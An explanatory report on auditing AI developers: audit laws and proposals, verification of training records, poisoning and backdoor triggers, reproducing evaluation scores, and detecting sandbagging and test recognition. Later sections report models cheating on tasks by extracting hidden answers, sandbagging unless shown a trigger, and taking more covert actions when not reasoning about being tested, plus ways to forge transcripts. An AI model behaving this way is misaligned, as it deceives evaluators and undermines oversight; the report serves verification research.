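In September 2026 California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI systems. AB 1405 will require anyone auditing an AI system's compliance with state law to register from 2029. Registered auditors can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the developer within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, which would let an inspector check their work later. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade, the independent verification organisation, for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks.

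Neither law requires an audit. Companies have an incentive to get one because if someone sues a company over harm caused by its model, the audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, according to Mondaq. Illinois's SB 315 makes audits compulsory.

Governor Gavin Newsom also asked four outside experts how to strengthen California's system, and the state published their recommendations in mid-November. The recommendations would make independent testing compulsory and let the state revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They also ask California to consider having the state assign verifiers to developers, as the Gujarat experiment did. Verifiers would have to give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes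 emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and its members can propose bills from 7 December.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill, would create two kinds of audit. Under the July text (*The FRONTIER Act*, 2026, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan), a large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The developer would pay, but the payment couldn't depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The text is unclear about how much officials would see. Under one clause they would get the redacted report, but another requires the developer to send them an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

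Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that this means enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A financial auditor doesn't have to make that kind of judgment and can approve a harmful company's accounts if they are accurate.

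OpenAI supports mandatory outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, according to a Politico report that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would let stricter state laws stand and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

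The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September copies the structure of a financial audit. Each company sets up internal controls, an internal team and then an outside auditor check them, and a committee of independent directors reads the reports. The accord is voluntary. National Law Review points out that it does not specify who counts as independent, what the auditor must test or whether anyone must publish the results.

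| Scheme | Is an audit compulsory? | Who hires the auditor? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | The developer, which can use them in court |
| California's November proposals | Yes | The developer, or possibly the state | Regulators, without redactions |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Yes, for large developers | The developer | Officials, and the public in redacted form |
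| White House accord | No | The developer | A committee of the developer's board |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. Embedded evaluators could notice tests and decisions that never reach a written report, but they may also grow close to the people they are judging. Andersen had staff working permanently in Enron's headquarters and still approved the company's accounts.

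### Whether paid verifiers would be strict

The main argument for licensed private verifiers is that governments can decide how much risk is acceptable but struggle to hire people who can measure it. Private organisations can pay more and change their methods faster than a regulator can change its rules. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored an earlier version of SB 813, according to a California State Assembly analysis. He argues that separate verifiers would also protect technical findings from politics. Gillian Hadfield, one of Newsom's four experts, proposed a similar system in 2023 with Jack Clark of Anthropic. In these systems, verifiers compete for developers' business, and the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that fails to meet its safety standards.

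Scholl worries about that competition in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-certified rating agencies to rate bundles of loans. If an agency refused to give a bundle the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant one. Agencies had reason to be lenient, because being strict would have lost them business immediately, while any penalty for leniency was years away and too small to threaten them. Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost.

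Customers might not push verifiers to be strict either. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code, but a company buying access to an AI model may prefer one with fewer restrictions, since other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. The threat of losing a licence also may not be credible. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. If only three organisations could assess the largest developers, a regulator would find it hard to close one.

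The FRONTIER Act tries to deter verifiers from being lenient. Under the July text, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find. But it may take a disaster to reveal that the precautions were inadequate, and a lenient verifier could collect fees for years before then.

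Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a central fund could partly restore that competition by rewarding verifiers for accuracy, at least on tests that someone else could repeat. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has proposed that companies and governments pool the money for evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

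Evaluators depend on developers for more than fees. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and the model it used came from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

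A central fund would not remove that pressure if developers could still refuse to let an evaluator back in. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a legal right to the records, staff and systems they need, although the developer could forbid them to copy or remove documents. However, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

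## Checking records of how a model was trained

Training is a calculation, so a verifier can check a developer's training records by repeating part of the calculation and comparing the result with what the developer recorded. This check is useful because outsiders usually can't confirm the records the way a bank can confirm a company's balance.

### From a chip's memory to a transcript

The verifier first needs a record of the training run that the developer could not have made up afterwards. In Shavit's design, software built into each chip occasionally pauses it briefly and saves a snapshot of its share of the model's weights to the developer's storage. The software also computes a fingerprint of those weights, which the chip keeps where the developer can't alter it. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in other weights just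 beforehand.

When the chip comes up for random inspection, the inspector reads the fingerprint, and the developer must supply the matching weights. The developer must also supply a training transcript showing how a run produced them, including the data in the order the run used it. Even one chip's share of the weights could take far more than 2^1,000,000 different values, and changing the data or settings would almost certainly have produced different weights. It should be very hard, then, to invent a false transcript that ends in the same weights. Shavit considers this plausible but does not prove it.

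The developer needs a transcript for every fingerprint an inspector finds, including those from small runs, because the inspector can't tell from the weights alone how long a run lasted. Storing these transcripts is expensive, since one checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes. The design also depends on the verifier knowing about every chip. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of logging weights on chips as medium and expect it to take one to five years.

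Few developers would give a regulator their data and weights, and even fewer would give them to a rival state. Shavit therefore proposes a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connections. The developer first hands over only fingerprints of the transcript. It later loads the real files onto the cluster, where both sides confirm that the files match the fingerprints and then repeat parts of the training run. The verifier learns whether the transcript passed and whether the run obeyed the rules, but never sees the data.

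Choi and colleagues point out that a government that repeated every training run in full would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Rounding differences also make two runs with the same data and settings produce different weights, so an honest developer might fail the check. And if a developer had found a false transcript that really did lead to the final weights, repeating the training it describes would not reveal that it was false.

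### Proof-of-Learning

Jia and colleagues introduced the basic method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) for a different purpose, which was to let a developer show that it had trained a model that somebody else claimed to own. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one, trains it on the recorded data, and measures how far the result is from the later one. If a run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints and the verifier repeats ten, the verifier does 1% of the original work.

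Other researchers soon found ways to pass this check with false transcripts. A forger could start from weights already close to the final ones, or create artificial data that pushed the weights in any direction they wanted.

Proof-of-Learning also assumes that forgers will use less computing power than the original run took, because otherwise they could just train their own model. A developer hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use twice as much as the run took. Unlike a thief, it also has the true transcript to work from.

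### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues designed their method, Proof-of-Training-Data, to stop this better-equipped forger. It requires a transcript to be faithful and unique. A transcript is faithful if training in the way it describes produces the recorded checkpoints. It is unique if the developer can't find a different dataset that would lead to the same final weights through genuine training, even with plenty of time to search.

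To test whether a segment is faithful, the verifier repeats it and calculates a reproduction error:

error = |V − W₁| / [½ × (|V − W₀| + |W₁ − W₀|)]

- W₀ is the recorded checkpoint at the start of the segment.
- W₁ is the recorded checkpoint at the end.
- V is the verifier's own result.
- The bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights.

If the weights moved about 100 units during the segment and the two end points are 2 units apart, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance, which must be large enough to allow for differences between honest repeats.

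The test that Choi and colleagues apply to every segment needs less computation. It works because language models are temporarily better at predicting text they have just trained on. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a passage, and Choi and colleagues define memorisation as the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on the passage. In a genuine run, memorisation of a passage peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it, and then fades. An invented checkpoint won't show this pattern. The verifier can check for the pattern by running the saved models on a small sample of passages, without any training.

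The verifier can use the same measurements to put an upper bound on how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. For each passage, the verifier measures how much memorisation rose during the segment. Passages the model trained on rarely score as low as the bottom tenth of unseen passages, but about 10% of skipped passages would. If 3% of the claimed passages score that low, at most about 30% of the claimed passages can have been skipped.

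Choi and colleagues make transcripts unique by taking away the developer's choice of starting weights and data order. The developer computes a fingerprint of every item in its dataset, adds a random number, and computes a fingerprint of the whole list. A public procedure uses this last fingerprint as a seed to generate both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one document changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order. A forger therefore can't choose convenient starting weights. It also can't design data to push the weights at a particular moment, because editing the data changes when the model will see it. This defence answered the published attacks on Proof-of-Learning, but Choi and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out new ones.

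### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues tried their method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and saved 18 checkpoints. They also examined models with up to one billion weights from the Pythia family, whose makers published the exact order of the training data. Memorisation was clearer in the larger Pythia models. It was weaker near the end of training, which is a problem because a developer might well hide a secret stage there.

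A developer can cheat by joining the start of one training run to the end of another, which hides the data used early in the second run. In the experiments, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the data reported before it. The developer could smooth out the jump by inventing checkpoints in between, but these failed the memorisation test even when the verifier used only 1% of the data. The test also distinguished honest segments from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

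Secretly added data is harder to detect because the verifier can't test a model's memory of text the verifier has never seen. Repeating the affected segment of training exposed the extra data, even when it made up only 5% of that segment and came from a different source. But the verifier has to repeat the right segment. A large addition to one segment is detectable because it moves the weights unusually far, and a few random repeats will reveal additions spread across the whole run. Choi and colleagues concede that they would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

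The new tests use as little as 1.3% of the computing power used in training, not counting any repeated segments. For a run the size of Grok 4's, that would still be about 20 times the computing power used to train GPT-3. A verifier could therefore manage with far less computing power than the developer has, but it would need its own large data centre, with chips that can reproduce the developer's calculations.

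### Repeating a calculation exactly

A verifier who allows no tolerance for rounding differences has to reproduce exactly how the developer's chip rounds. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. The correct sum is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 chip gives 0.0020, while its L40S gives 0.

Researchers fed carefully chosen numbers to three Nvidia chip designs to find out the order in which each one adds and where it rounds. They then wrote software that reproduces the chips' matrix products on an ordinary processor. The software's results matched the chips' in every digit, including for products of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The verifier has to know which chip the developer used but doesn't need to own one.

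Ordinary processors are far too slow to repeat much training this way. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that imitating AI chips in software costs around 10,000 times as much as using the chips. The method is therefore better suited to settling a dispute over a few operations.

A verifier with suitable chips can repeat much more. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched the original results bit for bit. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller dataset. The researchers made the software do its arithmetic in a fixed way and saved everything the next step depended on, including the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. Their method trains only a small set of added weights, so the checkpoints are far smaller than those of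 a full training run.

Xia and colleagues also tested whether a verifier could save work by focusing on suspicious-looking steps. The developer seals its records, and the verifier then draws extra samples from steps with unusual losses or weight changes. When the developer had altered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, the extra sampling cut audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. When the developer had skipped some steps, those steps mostly looked normal, and the audit took 38% longer than with purely random sampling.

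The savings are also somewhat optimistic because Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes knowing which steps were false, which a real verifier would not know. A developer could also make its reported losses look smooth. Random sampling is probably safer against a developer that knows how the verifier ranks suspicious steps.

### Fingerprinting every update

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) want researchers to bear the burden of proving how they trained the models in their papers. Their software fingerprints the weights and data at every update, and repeats a random 1% of updates on the developer's own chips while training continues. The verifier only has to check the resulting record, which requires one core of an ordinary processor. In the most favourable set-up, recording added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. The largest model they tested had two billion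 weights.

Because the software can repeat any update exactly, it detects added data as well as missing data. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, it detected additions that Choi and colleagues' statistical test missed.

However, all this happens on a computer that the developer controls. A scrambled program on that computer signs the record, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't take the program apart or imitate it. Such programs have a poor history. In *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation* (2004), Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi broke an early design that Liu and Sharma cite as a basis for theirs. A cryptographic proof could replace the scrambled program but would be much slower. The system may be good enough to discourage academics from cheating, but stopping a state's intelligence services would be much harder.

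These demonstrations were all far smaller than the training run of a leading model, which uses tens of thousands of chips at once.

### Reinforcement learning and secrecy

The defence based on a fixed data order fails for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. The model's attempts become the training data, so nobody can list the data in advance. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer that receives data in batches could compute a new seed for each batch, provided the batches are large enough. But a verifier would also have to check that the model produced those attempts, because the developer could have written some of them itself.

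*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports a small study of reinforcement learning in two simulated environments. Its checker repeated each recorded action and confirmed that the environment responded as logged. According to the study, this does not certify the original training or show that the log was truthful. Nobody appears to have run such a check on a large language model. This is a serious gap, because developers now use reinforcement learning extensively to teach models to reason and use software tools.

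Researchers have made more progress on secrecy, though none of it is ready for leading models. In Xia and colleagues' system, the auditor sees the data and weights. Liu and Sharma's records reveal less, but a verifier with only the final model can check fewer claims about the data than one that also has the training set. Baker and colleagues list building trusted clusters as one of the remaining tasks. Cryptographic proofs could make these clusters unnecessary, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each step of a fine-tuning run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proves that a finished model achieves a claimed score on chosen text without revealing its weights, but it does not show what data went into the model.

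### Accounting for a whole data centre

So far the verifier has checked whether the transcript of a single run is true. Baker and colleagues use the same checks to account for everything a data centre does. They propose six largely independent layers of verification for treaties. The layers are security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, power meters and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

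Partial re-execution is used mainly in the layer with sensors. The sensors estimate how much computing a data centre has done. The developer declares what it used the chips for, and the verifier repeats random parts of that work on secured chips. The declared work can include answering users and running ordinary scientific programs as well as training. The verifier then adds up the computing that the confirmed work required. If the sum nearly equals the sensors' estimate, little computing is left for a secret run. A developer whose computing is all accounted for also can't use vast amounts of it to forge a transcript.

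Baker and colleagues describe several ways to defeat these checks. For example, a developer could submit a "training program" that merely copies finished weights hidden in the data. Rerunning it would reproduce the recorded result exactly, although no training had taken place. To guard against this, the verifier could require every program to follow the standard structure of training, in which one part calculates the loss, a second works out how each weight should change to reduce it, and a third applies the changes. The verifier could then replace the second part with its own version and check whether the result stays the same.

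A developer could also exaggerate how much computing its declared work took and secretly use the difference for something else. It might claim to have run the same job twice, or pad its code with calculations that the chips never performed. The verifier can limit duplicate jobs, but Baker and colleagues think padded code would be harder to deal with.

Baker and colleagues expect that verifiers can control random hardware behaviour with little overhead while a model answers questions, but they are less sure that this is true during training. They also warn that the tests for forged transcripts are rules of thumb, so someone may invent an attack that passes all of them.

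### Why 250 documents can matter

A transcript that is wrong about 0.1% of the data is probably good enough for a rule that limits computing power, but not for a rule against hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

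The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet attacking them took no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

Producing gibberish is a narrow and fairly harmless behaviour, and the experiments don't show whether 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

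Suppose a developer secretly added 250 such documents, too few for Choi and colleagues' tests to find. A verifier that could exactly repeat a random 1% of updates would have a 92% chance of catching the developer if each document fell in a different update. If the developer packed ten documents into each of 25 updates, that chance would drop to 22%. Packing probably wouldn't make the attack much less efficient, because Souly and colleagues' attack lost efficiency only when poisoned documents made up a large share of a batch. Exact repetition therefore solves the problem of tolerance, but a verifier checking updates at random can still miss a few bad ones.

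The developer could instead leave the 250 poisoned documents in the transcript. Repeating the run would then confirm that the transcript was authentic, and Xia and colleagues exclude this case from what their system can detect, so someone would have to recognise the poisoned documents. If all the documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest models' training data would contain roughly 155 million documents. Software could easily pick out gibberish, but documents that teach a subtler behaviour might look ordinary.

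The developer may not know about the poisoned text either. Souly and colleagues considered outsiders who plant text on public websites and wait for developers to collect it. An honest developer could then hand over an authentic and complete training transcript for a model with a hidden trigger.

### What the model can do

An authentic transcript gives the verifier the exact weights that the run produced. Shavit proposes testing those weights on the trusted cluster, sometimes after fine-tuning them for a task to see what the model could learn to do. Using the exact weights prevents a developer from passing the tests with a different, weaker model. But the tests can still miss some behaviors, such as producing gibberish only after a secret phrase that the tester doesn't know.

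The model's abilities can also grow after the transcript ends. The developer can connect the model to new tools or let it work longer on each question without changing the weights. Or the developer can fine-tune the model on too few chips for Shavit's inspections to detect.

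## Checking a developer's own test results

When a developer reports that its model scored 12% on a test of hacking skill, the verifier has to check whether this model got that score and whether the test measures the danger the rule is about. The verifier can confirm the score fairly cheaply by repeating part of the test, which costs far less than training the model did. Repeating the test doesn't help the verifier confirm that it measures the danger, which takes expert judgment.

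### What the developer has to hand over

To reproduce a score, the verifier needs:

- the exact version of the model, identified by a fingerprint of its weights, and whether its safeguards were on
- the prompts, including any standing instructions
- the tools the model could use, and the software that connected it to them
- the limits on computing, time and attempts for each task
- the code or instructions that turned the model's answers into a score
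- a log of every attempt, including runs that the developer stopped or threw away

Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely includes a test's precise conditions or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Developers don't have to publish everything, though. UK AISI summarises advice from its Canadian counterpart that evaluators should be open about their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons. A verifier could see those details in confidence.

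An honest repeat of a test will rarely give exactly the same score, because developers usually run language models with some randomness. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each of 200 tasks. Two runs would differ by at least five percentage points about a third of the time, so the verifier can't treat a small difference as evidence of forgery. The verifier can also rerun the scoring code on the saved answers, which should reproduce the reported score exactly unless another AI model did the scoring.

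### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A model plays them through software called a harness, which shows it each screen and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, both published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

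The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record of long games. This extra memory affected scores more than the reasoning setting did. At the lowest setting, "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness.

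OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under those conditions and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead.

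Both of Astra's scores are genuine. The Standard harness compares different companies' models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how OpenAI's customers use its models. But a score is easy to misread when its harness isn't named. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

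OpenAI wanted a high score on these games, so it had a reason to look for settings that were lowering its model's score. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer wants a low score and could get one by leaving poor settings unchanged. Suppose a rule required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 70% on a test like this one. Astra could have been exempt with a true and fully reproducible score of 62.7%. To prevent this, the rule would have to name the harness or require the developer to use the best one it knows of.

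### Whether cheating counts

A score also depends on what the scorer accepts as a success. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts:

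| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so that interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

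A verifier that received only a final score would not know that this choice existed. With a log of every attempt, it could look for cheating and apply its own scoring rule. METR ran the tests itself, and OpenAI gave it the model's raw reasoning and a version of the model without some of the usual safeguards. But OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication and could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight.

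### Sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs

A developer may refuse to share its model's weights, and a verifier may not want to share its test questions. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that both sides load their material into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that other programs can't read. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement of which model, code and questions produced the result. The two sides then post this statement in a public register. The paper's prototype ran typical tests on Meta's Llama-3.1 model.

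The signature can be trusted only if the hardware is secure. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, that extracted signing keys from some of these systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the test runs in its own data centre. It would be safer for the verifier to use a machine guarded by someone other than the developer.

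With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't need to trust the hardware. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies the method to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, about 50 times as many as the model in *zkLLM*. It describes the method as still computationally intensive, although running it on graphics chips instead of ordinary processors might make it several orders of magnitude faster. These proofs also protect only the developer's secrets. In *zkLLMPoT*, the test text is part of the public claim, so the verifier can't hide its questions from the developer.

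Sealed hardware or a proof could confirm that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, but would not reveal that the same model could score 99.9% with a different harness.

### Results the developer leaves out

A developer's report can mislead even if every result in it is authentic. Suppose a rule limits a model's success rate on the 200-task test to 35%, and the model's true rate is 40%. A developer that ran the test 20 times and reported only the lowest score would report about 33.5% on average.

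A regulator could require developers to register tests in advance. The developer would have to state the model, harness, number of runs and scoring rule, then report every run. The FDA learns about drug trials in advance in a similar way. Registration is harder to enforce for AI because developers test their models constantly during training. A developer could try a test privately and register it only if the model did well, unless the verifier could see how the developer had used its computers.

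The verifier could also write the tests and keep them secret. The American standards agency NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen, or pick only the favourable ones. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record the questions. The verifier then has to write new ones for the next test or run the test in sealed hardware. Writing good questions also takes expertise, which placing the burden on developers was supposed to save.

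The cheapest remedy is to repeat a random sample of the developer's tests. If a developer reports 40 tests and has falsified four of them, a verifier that repeats ten has a 70% chance of including at least one of the four. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outside assessors can confirm developers' evaluations. But repeating a test reproduces any weakness in it and, like other spot checks, misses anything the developer left off the list.

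### Showing that an ability is absent

A single recorded success is enough to show that a model has an ability. If a log shows a model breaking into a test server without help, the verifier can confirm the ability by reading the log, however often the model failed before. An unsuccessful attempt shows only that the model did not succeed with those prompts, tools and time limits. Similarly, an upper bound on the failure rate calculated from trials without failures applies only to the conditions tested.

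Claims that a model can't do something depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its full ability. Google DeepMind relies on elicitation when it argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. Outside testers often have little time for it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological abilities, agreed to a five-day evaluation of Astra and got four working days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. People who want to misuse a model, by contrast, can keep trying for months after its release.

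Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one to outside experts. For a model that already exists, they list three:

- The developer has considered every important way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones.
- The testers have brought out the model's full ability.

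They list seven more for developers that use today's tests to predict the dangers of future models. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for somebody to stop training before the danger arrives.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the three assumptions when the worry is misuse by people. Testers can have more access than the public, for example by fine-tuning the model or using a version without safety training. If the public gets only restricted access, the testers' failure is decent evidence that others will fail too. The assumptions are much harder to justify when the worry is a model acting on its own, because the model might cause harm in ways nobody thought to test, or deliberately do badly on the tests. In 2024 they saw no clear way to justify a claim of full elicitation in that case.

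They want development to stop if tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer's justifications are inadequate. For models that might act dangerously on their own, this could amount to a ban until testing improves. A regulator could instead adopt the declarations without an automatic halt and give a test result less weight for each assumption the developer can't support. The experts would still have to judge the developer's justifications. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that completing a documentation checklist can't show that a test supports a claim.

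### Models that hold back

Even thorough testing may give a misleading result if the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A dishonest developer could train a model to do this, or a model might learn to do it without anyone intending it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports an experiment led by UK AISI that tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

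A red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, scoring below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the auditors. The auditors, a blue team of three or four people, then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity, but could not train the models.

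The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and was confident that only one model was fit for release, but that model was sandbagging. Software that looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity flagged the sandbagging model, but it also gave false alarms, and the team didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much the model's score on the whole test improved. The team used this method to identify the sandbagger it had missed and clear one honest model, but it also dropped its correct suspicion of the other sandbagger. It finished with two right out of five, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The team had not had time to train the second sandbagger on the test it was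 sandbagging. When the researchers did so later, the model's score rose by about 35 points.

Training on one correct answer restored full performance in both sandbagging models. But it also raised the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging by 10 points on a difficult science test, so an improvement doesn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. A verifier who measures a model's ability after this training doesn't need to know why the earlier score was low.

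To do this, the verifier needs permission to fine-tune the model, which most outside testers don't get. The verifier also needs correct answers to train it on, which may not exist for open-ended tasks such as scientific research. A model might also perform well in training but keep sandbagging elsewhere. The experiment involved too few models and auditors to give reliable detection rates, and models trained directly to underperform may be easier to fix than models that sandbag without being trained to.

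*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests a check for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) that needs only ordinary access to a model. The check compares the model's pattern of results across questions with the patterns of 171 genuine models, and flags unusual ones. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine models, it caught 80–100% of runs in which the model underperformed on particular questions. When the model underperformed uniformly, it caught only about 20% of runs in two of the three set-ups and 70% in the other. Even with a 91% detection rate, a flag would leave a verifier unsure, because if one model in ten were sandbagging, about half of the flagged models would be honest.

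Verifiers usually don't know a model's true ability, so they have nothing to compare a suspicious score with. *Propensities Please* (2026) instead compares a model's answers to the same harmless questions with and without a note describing them as a test of dangerous abilities. The researchers fine-tune the model on invented documents that make the note believable. If the model does much worse with the note on questions it answered correctly without it, it is probably holding back. The verifier has to allow for chance, since a model won't always answer the same question correctly twice. The method would also miss a model that held back in both versions.

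### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently in a test only if it has some sign that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether 746 transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test between 76% and 89% of the time. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. These figures measure how well models recognise tests when asked, and a model may not consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish such figures alongside their safety results.

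A model's written reasoning may reveal only some of its awareness that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that models' internal activity suggested they recognised a test on about 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In about 9% of transcripts from a separate alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test.

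The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers added such reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other experiments in which the effect differed in size and direction between models, and one in which adding or removing such reasoning had little or no effect.

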